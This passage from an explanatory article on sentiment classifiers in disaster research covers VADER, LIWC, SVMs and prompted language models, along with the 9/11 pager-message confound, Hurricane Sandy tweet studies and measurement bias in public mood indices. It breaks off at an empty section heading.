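# Sentiment Classifiers in Disasters and the Social Biases Found in Them

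## What sentiment classifiers measure and three ways they can be unfair

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of feeling in text, and a sentiment classifier is a program that does it. Companies use classifiers on product reviews, and disaster researchers began using them in earnest around 2010. *Flood of Techniques and Drought of Theories* (Shapouri, Soleymani and Rezayi, 2024) traces this interest to that year's Haiti earthquake. Researchers use the scores to estimate the mood of a town or region during a hurricane, wildfire, epidemic or period of unrest, and sometimes to find posts that need a fast response. Other researchers have asked whether the programs score people alike whatever their gender, race or dialect. Any such bias matters when an emergency office compares the mood of two towns, because the difference in scores may come from the program rather than the residents.

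After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, a Twitter user wrote that "puerto rico should be the ONLY THING in American News." *Detecting Perceived Emotions in Hurricane Disasters* (Desai, Caragea and Li, 2020) includes the post in a collection of 15,000 tweets, for which paid readers named the emotions they saw in each. They chose anger, annoyance and interest for this one.

A classifier could return any of three things for the same post. The first is a label, usually negative, neutral or positive, and here presumably "negative". The second is a valence score from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and about 0.25 would be reasonable here. The third is an emotion category such as anger, fear, joy or sadness, and some programs return several emotions at once.

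These three measurements don't always match. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) gives the example "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home", which contains anger but is positive overall. Surprise can be positive or negative. Two posts with the same low valence may also need different responses. A frightened resident may need to know where the shelter is, while an angry one may be complaining that the evacuation order came late.

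At best, most classifiers reproduce what a typical reader would see in the words, because they rely on judgments of perceived emotion like those Desai and colleagues studied. None of the three outputs measures what the writer feels, which may differ from what the words suggest in a joke, an official announcement or a post by someone putting on a brave face. Classifiers score these texts like any others.

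### Three families of classifier

A lexicon method scores a text using a list of words with preset values for feeling. For VADER, a widely used example, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of some 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500 of them. "Great" has the value 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Rules then adjust the values for exclamation marks, capitals, words like "extremely", negation and "but". In the invented post "The camp food is great, but the roads are horrible", assuming no other word is on the list, VADER halves the value before "but" and raises the value after it by half, giving 1.55 and −3.75, a total of −2.2. The program rescales the total to a number between −1 and +1 and labels anything at or below −0.05 negative, anything at or above +0.05 positive, and the rest neutral. Anyone can inspect the word list and the rules, but the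 method can miss a feeling that no single word conveys, as in the Puerto Rico post, where Desai and colleagues point out that no particular word indicates anger.

A trained classifier learns its own values from examples that people have labelled. A simple kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in the negative and the positive examples. If "stranded" occurs in 30 of 1,000 negative posts and 3 of 1,000 positive ones, its presence in a new post multiplies the odds of "negative" by ten, and the program combines such factors as if the words were independent. Support vector machines look for the boundary that best separates the classes. Later systems such as BERT are neural networks that learn first from a large amount of general text and then from the labelled posts, so they can take word order and context into account. Because labelling costs money, researchers have found shortcuts.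 *An Overview of Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, by Beigi, Hu and colleagues, describes classifiers that treat a smiley in a post as its label. However the examples are labelled, the classifier depends on them, so one trained only on posts about hurricanes has had little chance to learn that "the fire is contained" is good news.

The newest family is the prompted language model, a large model trained on general text that receives each post with written instructions. *Bridging the Urban Divide* (Ma, Kamili and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt it used for posts about the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The prompt defines a post as negative if it conveys complaint, fear, loss, danger or anger, even when facts are mixed in. Posts that convey relief, gratitude or praise are positive. Questions without clear emotion, shelter links and logistics are neutral, and the model must choose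 neutral when unsure. It returns a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. A prompt with no worked examples is "zero-shot" and one with a few is "few-shot". *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), on Bangladesh's July uprising, uses seven examples, including a sarcastic comment and one whose politics is only implied. The definitions in a prompt determine the labels, as the word list does in VADER, so changing the rule for logistics can change the measured mood of a city.

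### From single posts to the mood of a place

Researchers test a classifier on posts that people have already labelled. Accuracy is the share of posts that the classifier labels the same way people did. If 90 of 100 posts are neutral, a classifier that labels every post neutral is 90% accurate but identifies nobody in distress, so researchers also report precision and recall for each class. For negative posts, precision is the fraction of flagged posts that really are negative, and recall is the fraction of truly negative posts that the classifier flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. When there are several classes, researchers often report the unweighted average of their F1 scores, called macro-F1.

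A public mood index is a number for a place and time, made from the scores of many posts. The steps are much the same from study to study:

1. Collect posts by keyword. Ma and colleagues searched for "wildfire", "bushfire", "California fire", "CAfire" and "CALfire".
2. Locate them. A few posts carry coordinates. For the others, Ma and colleagues had a language model infer the place from the text and, where that failed, fell back on the location in the user's profile.
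3. Score each post.
4. Average by place and day.

Each step loses or distorts information. A keyword search misses people who describe the fire in other words. Locating and cleaning the posts reduced Ma and colleagues' dataset from 131,268 to 28,267. Scoring can also mislead. If "storm" or "flood" had a negative value in the word list, the index would fall merely because people had started talking about the disaster. *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content* (2022) reports checking for this and finding no such words in the two lists it uses.

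Studies also average posts in different ways. *A Twitter Tale of Three Hurricanes* (2018) plots the daily share of negative, neutral and positive posts for Harvey, Irma and Maria. Ma and colleagues instead subtract all negative posts so far from all positive ones and divide by the sum of the two. The result runs from −1 to +1 and is steadier from day to day, but it ignores neutral posts. Five positive and ten negative posts give −0.33 however many neutral posts the city sent.

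Now suppose that the index is simply the share of negative posts. Call the true share p. Let r be the fraction of negative posts that the classifier catches (its recall) and f the fraction of all other posts that it wrongly flags. Then

observed negative share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the program catches 70% of negative posts (r = 0.7) and wrongly flags 15% of the others (f = 0.15). Out of 1,000 posts, 300 of them truly negative, it catches 210 and wrongly flags 105. The index is then 31.5%, close to the true 30%, but only because the 90 missed posts and 105 false alarms happen to nearly cancel. If a disaster doubles the true share to 60%, the program catches 420 negative posts and wrongly flags 60 others, so the index is 48%.

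| True negative share | Observed share | Accuracy | F1 (negative class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 83.5% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 31.5% | 80.5% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 48.0% | 76.0% | 0.78 |

The index multiplies every change by r − f, here 0.55, so a true rise of 30 points appears as 16.5. It makes calm days look worse than they are and terrible days look better. The F1 score doesn't reflect these errors and is highest in the row where the index is furthest off.

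Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better index either. A more cautious program might miss 100 of the 300 negative posts and raise only 20 false alarms. It would be 88% accurate, compared with 80.5% for the program above, but it would put the negative share at 22% when the true share is 30%, because its misses far outnumber its false alarms.

Statisticians call estimating shares "quantification", as distinct from labelling single items. In *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, Moreo and Sebastiani (2020) argue that nearly everyone who classifies tweets really wants the shares, and that plain "classify and count" does worse the further the true shares drift from those in the training examples. Disasters cause a large drift. The standard correction rearranges the formula: p = (observed share − f) ÷ (r − f). With 48% observed, this gives (0.48 − 0.15) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15) = 0.60, which matches the true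 share of 60%. With three classes, the same method requires solving three linear equations together.

However, the correction uses values of r and f estimated from labelled posts, which may come from an earlier or calmer time. Suppose new slang or a new kind of complaint cuts r from 0.7 to 0.5 during the event. The index is then 36%, and the correction, still using 0.7, gives 38% when the true figure is 60%. Labelling a few hundred posts from the event itself would reveal the problem, but that is a lot of work during a fire.

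### Tone is not urgency

A post can be urgent without expressing strong sentiment. An invented example is "Lincoln High shelter needs insulin by 6 pm. Use the east entrance, Route 9 is closed." It expresses no anger or fear, and under the logistics rule in the Los Angeles prompt it would most likely be labelled neutral. An index that drops neutral posts would leave it out. A dispatcher would want to see it before a furious post about a cancelled football match, which would score as strongly negative but needs no emergency response.

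Urgency classification sorts posts by how quickly someone should act on them, whatever their tone. It needs its own labels, because people who label feelings and people who label needs will disagree about a post like the one on insulin. Fear and need often occur together, so a sentiment score may be somewhat useful as a rough filter, but it will miss people who ask for help calmly.

### Mention, author and participation bias

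The word "bias" covers three different faults here, and a program can have any one of them without the others.

Mention bias is a change in score that a name or group word causes when the rest of the text stays the same. The usual test fills the blank in a template sentence, such as "[Person] feels angry", with different names. Using "Ebony" and then "Amanda" makes a counterfactual pair, two sentences identical except for the name. If the program returns a valence of 0.24 for one and 0.30 for the other, the name must have caused the gap. A single pair may reflect an oddity of one name, so *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of sentiment research, calls a model gender-biased only if its scores differ consistently or significantly between female and male names. Testing for this takes many sentences, and the best-known set is the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad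 (2018) built its 8,640 template sentences for an audit, a systematic outside test of existing systems, in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*.

If one post in twenty contains a name that lowers its score by 0.06, the average in a city's mood index falls by 0.003, which nobody would notice. If half of the posts contain such names, the average falls by 0.03, which begins to distort comparisons between neighbourhoods. Ranking individual posts is worse, because the full 0.06 then applies to one person's message.

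Author bias is lower accuracy on texts written by members of some groups, even when the texts don't mention any group. After a flood in Dublin, a resident might write that the lads clearing the road are deadly. "Deadly" is warm praise in Irish English, but a word list built elsewhere may well count it as a threat. Template sentences cannot detect this bias because researchers write them all in one standard variety, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave accuracy across demographic groups as a separate question for later work. Author bias also affects the share formula. Suppose r is 0.7 for two towns, but f is 0.30 for one town's dialect and 0.15 for the other's. If 30% of posts are truly negative in both towns, the index is 42% in the first and 31.5% in the second, and an official would see a gap in morale that does not exist.

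Participation bias is distortion caused by some groups posting less than others, or not at all. *Beyond What Is Visible* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) describes social media users as a self-selected population and treats the posts it collects as observations of people visible on the platform. Suppose half of a town lives in a well-connected district where 40% of people are in distress, and half in a poorer one where 80% are. The true figure for the town is 60%. If nine posts in ten come from the well-connected district, a classifier that makes no mistakes will report 44%. Heavy posters within a district skew the average in the same way. The correction with r and f does not fix this, because it recovers the share among posts and the error comes from who wrote them. The office would have to survey residents directly or weight the posts by where people live, which still assumes that the few who post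 from the poorer district are typical of it.

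## Counting emotion words and the September 11 pager study, 2001 to 2014

Psychologists were measuring emotion in large collections of text well before disaster researchers began studying Twitter. Their usual tool was Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) traces to the early 1990s. LIWC is the simplest kind of lexicon method. It has lists of words for categories such as anger, anxiety and sadness, and it calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list.

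The invented message "I hate this. Call home, I am worried." has eight words. "Hate" is on the anger list and "worried" on the anxiety list, so the message scores 12.5% for anger, 12.5% for anxiety and 0% for sadness. The 2007 version has almost 4,500 words in 76 categories, and a word can belong to several of them. All words in a category count the same, so "exceptional" food and "okay" food get equal scores, as Hutto and Gilbert point out. The lists also leave out emoticons, acronyms and slang.

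Counting emotion words worked well in an early study of a disaster. Cohn, Mehl and Pennebaker (2004), in *Linguistic Markers of Psychological Change Surrounding September 11, 2001*, downloaded the online diaries of 1,084 Americans for the two months before the attacks, as a baseline, and the two months after. Negative emotion words rose sharply and returned to their earlier level after two weeks, while the writers' tone stayed more distant for longer. Diarists who hardly wrote about the attacks changed their language in much the same way, so the change is hard to explain just by the unpleasant words anyone would use to describe an attack, whatever their mood. The study could not show how Americans without an online diary felt.

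### Anger in the pager messages

In November 2009 WikiLeaks released a log of messages sent to American pagers around the time of the attacks. Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff, psychologists at Mainz University in Germany, analyzed it with LIWC and published the results in 2010. According to Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010), the log held 573,000 records and 6.4 million words from more than 85,000 pagers.

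The team divided the day into more than 200 short blocks, starting at 6:45 a.m., two hours before the first crash, and ending at 12:44 a.m. For each block they calculated the percentages of words expressing sadness, anxiety and anger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Anger trumped terror on 9/11* reports that sadness rose slightly, while anxiety jumped after each crash and tower collapse, then quickly fell back to normal. Anger appeared right after the first crash and kept climbing, apart from brief pauses around President Bush's two speeches, until it reached ten times its early-morning level.

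The psychologists suggested that the anger curve might help explain individual acts of discrimination after the attacks, and even the country's confrontational policy.

### One pager and 5,974 alerts

Cynthia Pury, a Clemson University psychologist who studies courage, downloaded the same log to look for signs of it. LIWC reports totals, but Pury opened the messages in Excel, which shows them line by line. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, she soon noticed one message repeating thousands of times.

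Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 messages for every word on LIWC's anger list and found 16,624 instances. Of these, 5,974, or 35.9%, came from nearly identical messages to a single pager. Each was an automatic alert that a computer in a certain cabinet needed a reboot, followed by the word "CRITICAL" and the date and time. LIWC's anger list includes "critical", as in a critical remark, but in these alerts the word almost certainly meant "urgent".

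The first alert came at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving about 46 every five minutes. That rate held steady while people sent fewer and fewer messages, so the alerts made up a growing share of the traffic, reaching one message in six in the last five-minute block. Each alert contained one anger word, so the alerts alone contributed about 0.17 anger words per message to that block's average, compared with an average of 0.019 before the first crash. Pury's measure differs a little from the original percentages, but on these figures one pager could have produced most of the tenfold rise.

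The Mainz team probably made the problem worse by counting only words that LIWC recognised, a precaution they took because the log was full of technical codes. If LIWC recognised only "in", "at" and "critical" in an alert, a third of the counted words were anger words, because LIWC classed "critical" as one.

Without the alerts, the correlation between the time of day and anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20, where 1 would be a perfectly steady rise and 0 no trend. Anger words still roughly doubled after the first crash, from 0.019 to 0.039 per message, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but they hardly rose after that (a correlation of 0.08). Some of the increase after the crash may also come from automated messages, since Pury removed the alerts to only one pager and the other 10,650 anger words could include more machine-generated text.

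In the formula for a public mood index, the share of messages wrongly flagged as angry (f) grew hour by hour while the true share (p) stayed roughly level. A single accuracy figure for LIWC, measured on a sample from the whole day, would not have shown this. An error that grows over time creates a false trend, whereas a constant error mostly shifts or flattens the curve.

Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) replied in the same journal with *Automatic or the people?*, whose subtitle mentions "lessons learned for the analysis of large digital data sets". The section *Dirty* of the textbook *Bit by Bit* cites both this reply and Pury's letter for the finding that the rise in anger disappears without the alerts, so the two sides seem to have agreed on the main point. The textbook's claim that removing the alerts "completely eliminates" the increase is slightly too strong, given the doubling after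 the first crash. Pury's correction did not extend to the rest of the 2010 timeline. An alert about a reboot contains no obvious word of fear or grief, so removing the alerts should leave the spikes in anxiety nearly unchanged.

### Machine text and duplicates

The pager study became a standard teaching example of what can go wrong with large text collections. *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, a course handout, uses it to introduce the problem of bots, automated social media accounts that pre-2018 estimates put at 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts. The handout also suggests that the alerts probably came from systems that the attacks had disrupted. If so, the disaster produced the machine text, and a comparison with an ordinary day would not have removed its effect. Automated flood warnings or road closure notices could cause the same problem, since they increase just when researchers want to know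 how residents feel.

Pury recommended treating each message as a unit, reading samples of every key word in context, and looking for repeated false alarms. The handout likewise advises looking at text as well as analyzing it.

Deleting duplicates automatically is a cruder remedy, and it could have failed in two ways on the pager log. The alerts were nearly identical but had different dates and times, so a filter for exact copies could have missed them. One of the most frequent messages was "Call me", which thousands of frightened people may have sent independently, and a filter would have reduced these to a single message. Reposts on social media are similarly ambiguous, since someone who shares a neighbour's angry post may be angry too or may just be passing on news. *Bit by Bit* concludes that no single technique guarantees clean data and that the best protection is to understand how the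 data were created.

### How VADER turns words into a score

LIWC remained popular after the pager study. ISTSS, a society of trauma researchers, says that most studies of tweets about collective traumas use LIWC's dictionaries. Many disaster researchers instead adopted VADER, released in 2014, which needs no training examples, runs on a laptop, and covers the slang and emoticons that LIWC leaves out.

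VADER's rules have numbers attached, and these came from an experiment. Hutto and Gilbert took 30 tweets and wrote six to ten versions of each, changing only features such as punctuation or capitals. Thirty people then rated how strong the feeling was. One exclamation mark added about 0.29 points to the strength of a tweet, a word like "extremely" also added about 0.29, and capitals added 0.73. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the version in a free Python toolkit, apply the rules in this order:

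1. Look up the value of each word.
2. If the word is in capitals and the rest of the post is not, move its value 0.733 further from zero.
3. Check the three words before it. "Very" moves the value up to 0.293 further from zero, and "barely" moves it as much closer. "Not", "never" or "without" multiplies it by −0.74.
4. If the post contains "but", reweight the values before and after it.
5. Add up the values. For each exclamation mark, up to four, move the total 0.292 further from zero.
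6. Divide the total x by √(x² + 15), which gives a score between −1 and +1.

Under the third rule, "not great" scores 3.1 × −0.74 = −2.29, a little milder than "horrible" at −2.5. The last rule turns the total of −2.2 for the post about camp food and bad roads into −0.49.

The final division also makes it hard for a post to count as neutral. The neutral band, from −0.05 to +0.05, corresponds to totals between about −0.19 and +0.19, and even the mild word "okay", worth 0.9, gives 0.23 on its own. One word from the list is therefore usually enough to make a post positive or negative, however long the post is. VADER adds up values without dividing by length, whereas in LIWC one emotion word counts for less in a longer text.

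### Scoring a disaster post by hand

Here is an invented post from a flooded town: "Relief trucks never came to Route 9. Is it SAFE to drive out? Emergency phones are down!!" In this example, only three of its words have scores. "Relief" and "safe" are worth +2 each, about as much as "good" (1.9), and "emergency" is worth −1.5, the same as "sucks". The scores for the three words are round numbers chosen for illustration, not values from VADER's list.

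| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "Relief" | +2 | 2.000 |
| "SAFE", in capitals | 2 + 0.733 | 4.733 |
| "Emergency" | −1.5 | 3.233 |
| Two exclamation marks | 2 × 0.292 | 3.817 |
| Final division | 3.817 ÷ √(3.817² + 15) | **0.70** |

VADER would label this post strongly positive, though its writer has no supplies or working phone line and doesn't know whether the road is passable. It scores "relief" as a feeling, but here the word means aid, which did not arrive. The negation rule doesn't correct this because it checks only the words before "relief", and "never" comes after it. "Safe" is part of a question, which VADER scores like a statement. The capitals and exclamation marks, which a reader would take as signs of alarm, raise the score further.

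If the writer had put "It is not SAFE to drive out", "SAFE" would score 2.733 × −0.74 = −2.02 and the post would score −0.48. The post would move from clearly positive to clearly negative, though the writer's situation would be about the same. The opposite error occurs in "Emergency shelter is open at Lincoln High", which is good news but scores −0.36 because of the word "emergency" alone. These errors may partly cancel in a mood index, but the balance depends on whether people are mostly announcing shelters or mostly asking about them, and that changes during a disaster.

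Hashtags also cause errors. VADER gives "#safe" no value unless someone removes the "#" first, so this seemingly trivial cleaning step can change the result for thousands of posts.

### Words judged out of context

The ten people who rated each word for VADER saw it without context, so they could not know whether a post would use "relief" to mean blankets or gratitude. The test for keeping a word also allowed a lot of disagreement. Hutto and Gilbert dropped a word if its average rating was exactly zero or if the standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings spread, was 2.5 or more. If six raters gave a word +2 and four gave it −2, the standard deviation would be about 2, and the word would stay on the list with a mild value of +0.4, which no rater had given it. According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the list records the standard deviation for every word,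 but the program uses only the average.

Such problems were hard to foresee from VADER's published accuracy. On about 4,200 tweets, Hutto and Gilbert report an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. The correct answer in that test was the average rating of 20 people. VADER's word values are also averages of many people's ratings, which makes it less surprising that VADER came closer to the group average than one person did. Most of the tweets came from Twitter's public timeline, where "relief" more often describes a feeling than it does in disaster posts, and 200 were invented to test VADER's rules. On posts about the 2025 Los Angeles fires, VADER's F1 score was 0.20.

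Researchers can adapt the list to their subject. The vaderSentiment instructions for adding a word are to find ten independent raters, check that the spread of their ratings does not exceed 2.5, and enter the average. A flood researcher could have ten people rate "relief" as it appears in posts about floods and replace the old value. But the same flood produces both "relief trucks never came" and "what a relief, Mum is home", and the list allows only one value for the word. Hutto and Gilbert acknowledge this problem with the example of "catch", which is negative when it means a drawback in a contract and neutral when it means the fish someone caught. VADER did better on their general tweets than a program that tries to choose the right sense of each word, but they did not test either program on posts about a disaster.

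## Hurricane Sandy and the first trained classifiers, 2010 to 2017

A classifier trained on posts from a disaster can learn that people there mostly use "relief" to mean blankets and water, while a word list gives the word the same value in every disaster. Researchers began building such classifiers after the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, when volunteers processed some 80,000 text messages from inside the country. Cornelia Caragea, a computer scientist, and colleagues trained classifiers to sort short messages from Haiti by the most urgent need, so that aid groups and families could find them. Sentiment scoring came soon after, when Nagy and Stamberger used emoticons and dictionaries of feeling words to score tweets about the September 2010 gas explosion in San Bruno, California.

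Beigi and colleagues expected sentiment analysis to help emergency responders find posts that improve situational awareness, or knowledge of what is happening on the ground. Neppalli, Caragea and colleagues (2017), in *Sentiment analysis during Hurricane Sandy in emergency response*, hoped to show responders people's main worries, their panics and the regions worst affected. Castillo writes in *Big Crisis Data* that social media provides more data at a much lower cost than surveys or direct observation, but warns of a "streetlight effect", in which scientists search where searching is easy.

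Responders hesitated, partly because they couldn't tell whether the people tweeting about a disaster were anywhere near it. There was also too much to read. Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey on 29 October 2012, and Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted in Allen's *Big Bias* (2013), put the number of tweets between 27 October and 1 November at more than 20 million, or about 39 a second. Kate Starbird, who studies how crowds behave online during crises, points out in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2014) that much of such a stream is noise to anyone looking for reports from the site.

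### Training a classifier on 602 tweets

Neppalli and colleagues followed a procedure typical of the period. They collected 12.9 million tweets from 26 October to 12 November 2012, using keywords such as "sandy" and "hurricane".

They first drew 700 tweets at random and asked three volunteers from their laboratories to label each one positive, negative or neutral. They threw out the 98 on which the volunteers disagreed. That left 602 tweets, of which 249 were positive, 216 negative and 137 neutral.

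Next they turned each tweet into a row of numbers, called features. For the first set of features, they removed common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and counted each stem. The second set recorded signs of feeling: the density of words from a list of positive and negative terms, smiling and frowning emoticons, acronyms such as "smh" (shaking my head), exclamation and question marks, and the output of SentiStrength, a lexicon program for short informal texts. SentiStrength gives every text a positive score from 1 to 5 and a negative score from −1 to −5.

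Then they fitted the classifier. They tried naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "positive" and a score below zero means "negative".

In an invented example, a classifier scores the tweet "Still no power in Hoboken smh :(" by adding a constant of 0.2 to weights of −0.5 for "power", −0.1 for "Hoboken", −0.4 for "smh" and −0.8 for the frown. The total is −1.6, so the tweet is negative. "Power" has no obvious feeling in a general dictionary, but a classifier trained on Sandy tweets can give it a negative weight because people used it to complain about blackouts. In "Power is back, thank you", a weight of 1.1 for "thank" would bring the total to 0.8, making the tweet positive.

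The program finds the weights by making this quantity as small as possible:

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (sum of the penalties)

A tweet has no penalty if its score is on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it. Otherwise the penalty is the distance by which the score falls short of that point. The researcher chooses a number, C, that sets how heavily these penalties count. With a large C, the program will give a heavy weight to a word that appears in only one or two training tweets, just to get those tweets right, and that weight may be useless on new tweets. This is a serious danger with only a few hundred examples. When Neppalli and colleagues raised C from 0.1 to 1, accuracy fell steadily from 75.9% to 71.6%.

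To measure accuracy, they split the tweets into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table gives results for the 465 tweets the volunteers labelled positive or negative.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "positive" | 53.5% |
| SentiStrength alone | 59.1% |
| Best result with Nagy and Stamberger's features | 64.3% |
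| SVM, signs of feeling only | 68.0% |
| SVM, word counts only | 72.3% |
| Naive Bayes, both sets | 73.3% |
| SVM, both sets | 75.9% |

Training on the event clearly helped, since word counts alone beat every dictionary in the table, as one would expect if words like "power" had acquired a local meaning. The SVM's lead over naive Bayes is less secure, because it comes to about 12 tweets out of 465 and each figure is uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

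The 75.9% accuracy also overstates the system's performance. The test excluded neutral tweets and the 98 tweets on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. In use, SentiStrength first decided which tweets were neutral and passed only the rest to the SVM, so any tweet it wrongly called neutral never reached the better classifier. Neural networks have since replaced classifiers of this kind in most research.

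### Negative tweets closer to the storm

Neppalli and colleagues then applied the classifier to the 74,708 tweets that had coordinates, about 0.6% of the collection. These tweets came from around the world over 18 days. For each day they mapped the tweets' average position and measured how far each one lay from the point where Sandy made landfall.

They summarised the distances with skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. Skewness is high when most tweets come from near the landfall point and a few come from around the world. It rose as the storm approached, peaked around the time of the storm's greatest impact, and fell quickly afterwards as the tweets dispersed. Positive and negative tweets both followed this pattern, but the negative ones clustered closer to the storm throughout.

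The comparison with positive tweets matters because Sandy struck one of the most crowded parts of the United States, where any set of American tweets might cluster. A gap between positive and negative tweets needs a further explanation. The natural one is fear and loss near the storm, but the study does not exclude another. The SVM's features included single words, so it may have learned to associate "Jersey" with bad news. Since people who mention New Jersey are likely to be near it, the training examples would then have produced part of the pattern.

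Neppalli and colleagues suggest that responders could direct relief towards strongly negative clusters near the landfall point. They concede that sentiment alone cannot make a tweet useful to responders. For example, the tweet they print to illustrate the negative class is from someone who expects Sandy to ruin a week's work schedule. They also did not compare the clusters with any record of damage or need. Their map shows that tone varied with distance from landfall, a distance the weather service could already measure, but it does not show whether the clusters would have led crews to streets that needed help.

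### Calm bulletins travelled further

The same study looked at which tweets people passed on, using a measure called emotional divergence. It takes SentiStrength's positive score p and negative score n:

emotional divergence = (p − n) ÷ 10

A tweet with no detectable feeling scores 1 and −1, for a divergence of 0.2. One person hoped the storm would be terrible because it would make for perfect sleep, and SentiStrength scored that tweet 3 and −5, for a divergence of 0.8. A purely positive or purely negative tweet cannot exceed 0.6, because its other score stays at 1 or −1. Values above 0.6 therefore always indicate mixed feelings, while 0.6 itself could come from pure rage or a milder mixture.

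Other users had retweeted 5,823 of the tweets with coordinates and had not retweeted the other 68,885. Neppalli and colleagues compared how common each level of divergence was in the two groups. Low divergence was relatively more common among the retweeted tweets, and the ratio between the groups dropped sharply between 0.5 and 0.8. The full collection gave a similar result. An earlier study of the Oscars, sport and product launches had found instead that emotionally mixed tweets spread more. Neppalli and colleagues suspect the difference arises because people in disasters want information. A report that LaGuardia airport was flooded got 251 retweets, while the tweet hoping for a terrible storm got two.

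To check this, they used about 1,000 tweets from each of 26 disasters in 2012 and 2013, which other researchers had labelled informational or conversational. The share of informational tweets fell as divergence rose. This supports the explanation, although the analysis doesn't separate the effect of a tweet's tone from the effect of its author's audience. News organisations write neutral bulletins and also have many followers, so the bulletins might have spread widely whatever their tone.

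This result complicates mood indices, because almost half of the 12.9 million tweets were retweets. If the most widely shared posts are unemotional bulletins, an index that counts every copy will move towards neutral as the news spreads, even if nobody has calmed down.

### Watching fear after an official alert

Brynielsson and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion classification of social media posts for estimating people's reactions*, also trained classifiers on Sandy tweets, but wanted to help the officials who send warnings. An official who has just told a town to evacuate may want to know whether people are frightened, angry or reassured, and whether to change the tone of a second message. A single negative label cannot separate fear from anger, so the researchers had people sort tweets into positive, anger, fear and other.

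An SVM again did best, with about 60% accuracy. The other Sandy study reached 75.9%, but with two classes instead of four. Random guessing would be right about half the time with two classes and 25% of the time with four equally common ones.

The errors would flatten a trend, as in any mood index. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of fearful tweets and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong classes, so that it marks 13.3% of the other tweets as fearful. If the true share of fear rises from 10% to 30% after an alert, the measured share rises from 18% to about 27%. The official would see the right direction but a little under half of the rise.

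The team built the classifier into a tool for Alert4All, a European project on public warnings. The tool plots emotions as curves over time and marks when officials sent messages, which a user can read by pointing at the marks. The developers demonstrated it in Munich in autumn 2013, using a fictitious crisis. The demonstration could show that the parts worked together, but not that the curves match real residents' fear or that officials make better decisions with the tool.

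Inferring cause and effect from such a display would be difficult in any case. Officials send alerts when a storm is getting worse, so fear may rise after an alert because of the storm rather than the alert. Alerts also contain words like "danger" and "evacuate", and people who repost them add those words to the stream whether or not they are afraid. Similarly, one computer's reboot notices raised the count of angry words in the September 11 pager log.

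### Counting tweets to estimate damage

Neither classifier was tested against the damage the storm caused. Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity*, though mainly with a simpler signal, the number of tweets. They could locate 9.7 million of their 52.55 million messages, in many cases by inferring the location from the user's profile. They then compared tweets per person in each area with the cost of damage per person, estimated from insurance claims and federal aid.

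Across 50 American metropolitan areas, people tweeted less about Sandy the farther they were from its path. Beyond about 1,200 to 1,500 km, distance made no difference. So tweet counts alone show much of the geographic pattern that Neppalli and colleagues found with a classifier.

The abstract describes the correlation between tweets and damage as strong, but the figures in the preprint are more modest. From the third day on, Kendall's coefficient was 0.25 and Spearman's was 0.35. Both coefficients compare the ranking of areas by tweets with their ranking by damage, on a scale from −1 to 1.

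Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of areas in which the one with more tweets per person also had more damage per person, minus the share in which it had less. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.25 means 62.5% against 37.5%. If an official had one crew and sent it to whichever of two areas had more tweets per person, it would go to the harder-hit area 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

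The correlation is real but too weak to replace inspection. It may still be worth having, because tweets cost almost nothing and arrive within days. One of the researchers, Yury Kryvasheyeu, told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Twitter May Be Faster Than FEMA Models for Tracking Disaster Damage*, that "the biggest surprise was that this actually works so well". FEMA is the federal agency that pays much of the disaster aid. The correlation was weakest at the peak of the storm, when people were tweeting about it everywhere, and stronger for activity that persisted afterwards. People still writing about a hurricane a week later are more likely to have lost something than those who comment as it approaches, so responders have to wait for the better signal.

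Members of the same team had earlier found that emotion in Sandy tweets followed an easily recognisable pattern, and had proposed "sentiment sensing" as a way to detect and locate disasters. But the abstracts of both the preprint and the journal version name activity per person as the predictor of damage costs. In a passage of the journal version quoted in iRevolutions' *New Findings*, they advise officials to monitor activity levels, the rate of original posts, and the rate of reposting, and to look for persistent activity after the disaster, but do not recommend monitoring sentiment.

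The two signals measure different things, which may explain some of this. Damage gives people a reason to write about a storm, but their posts may be calm or desperate. A post listing the closed roads in a wrecked town raises the activity count without adding to the negative share, while a furious post about a cancelled flight from someone far away adds to the negative share. Counting posts also requires no classifier, so there are no errors in classifying tone to correct, though the count still depends on the keywords and locations. Sentiment may still be a good measure of mood. Insurance claims can't be used to test that, and researchers later used surveys to do so.

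### Crawford and Finn's objections

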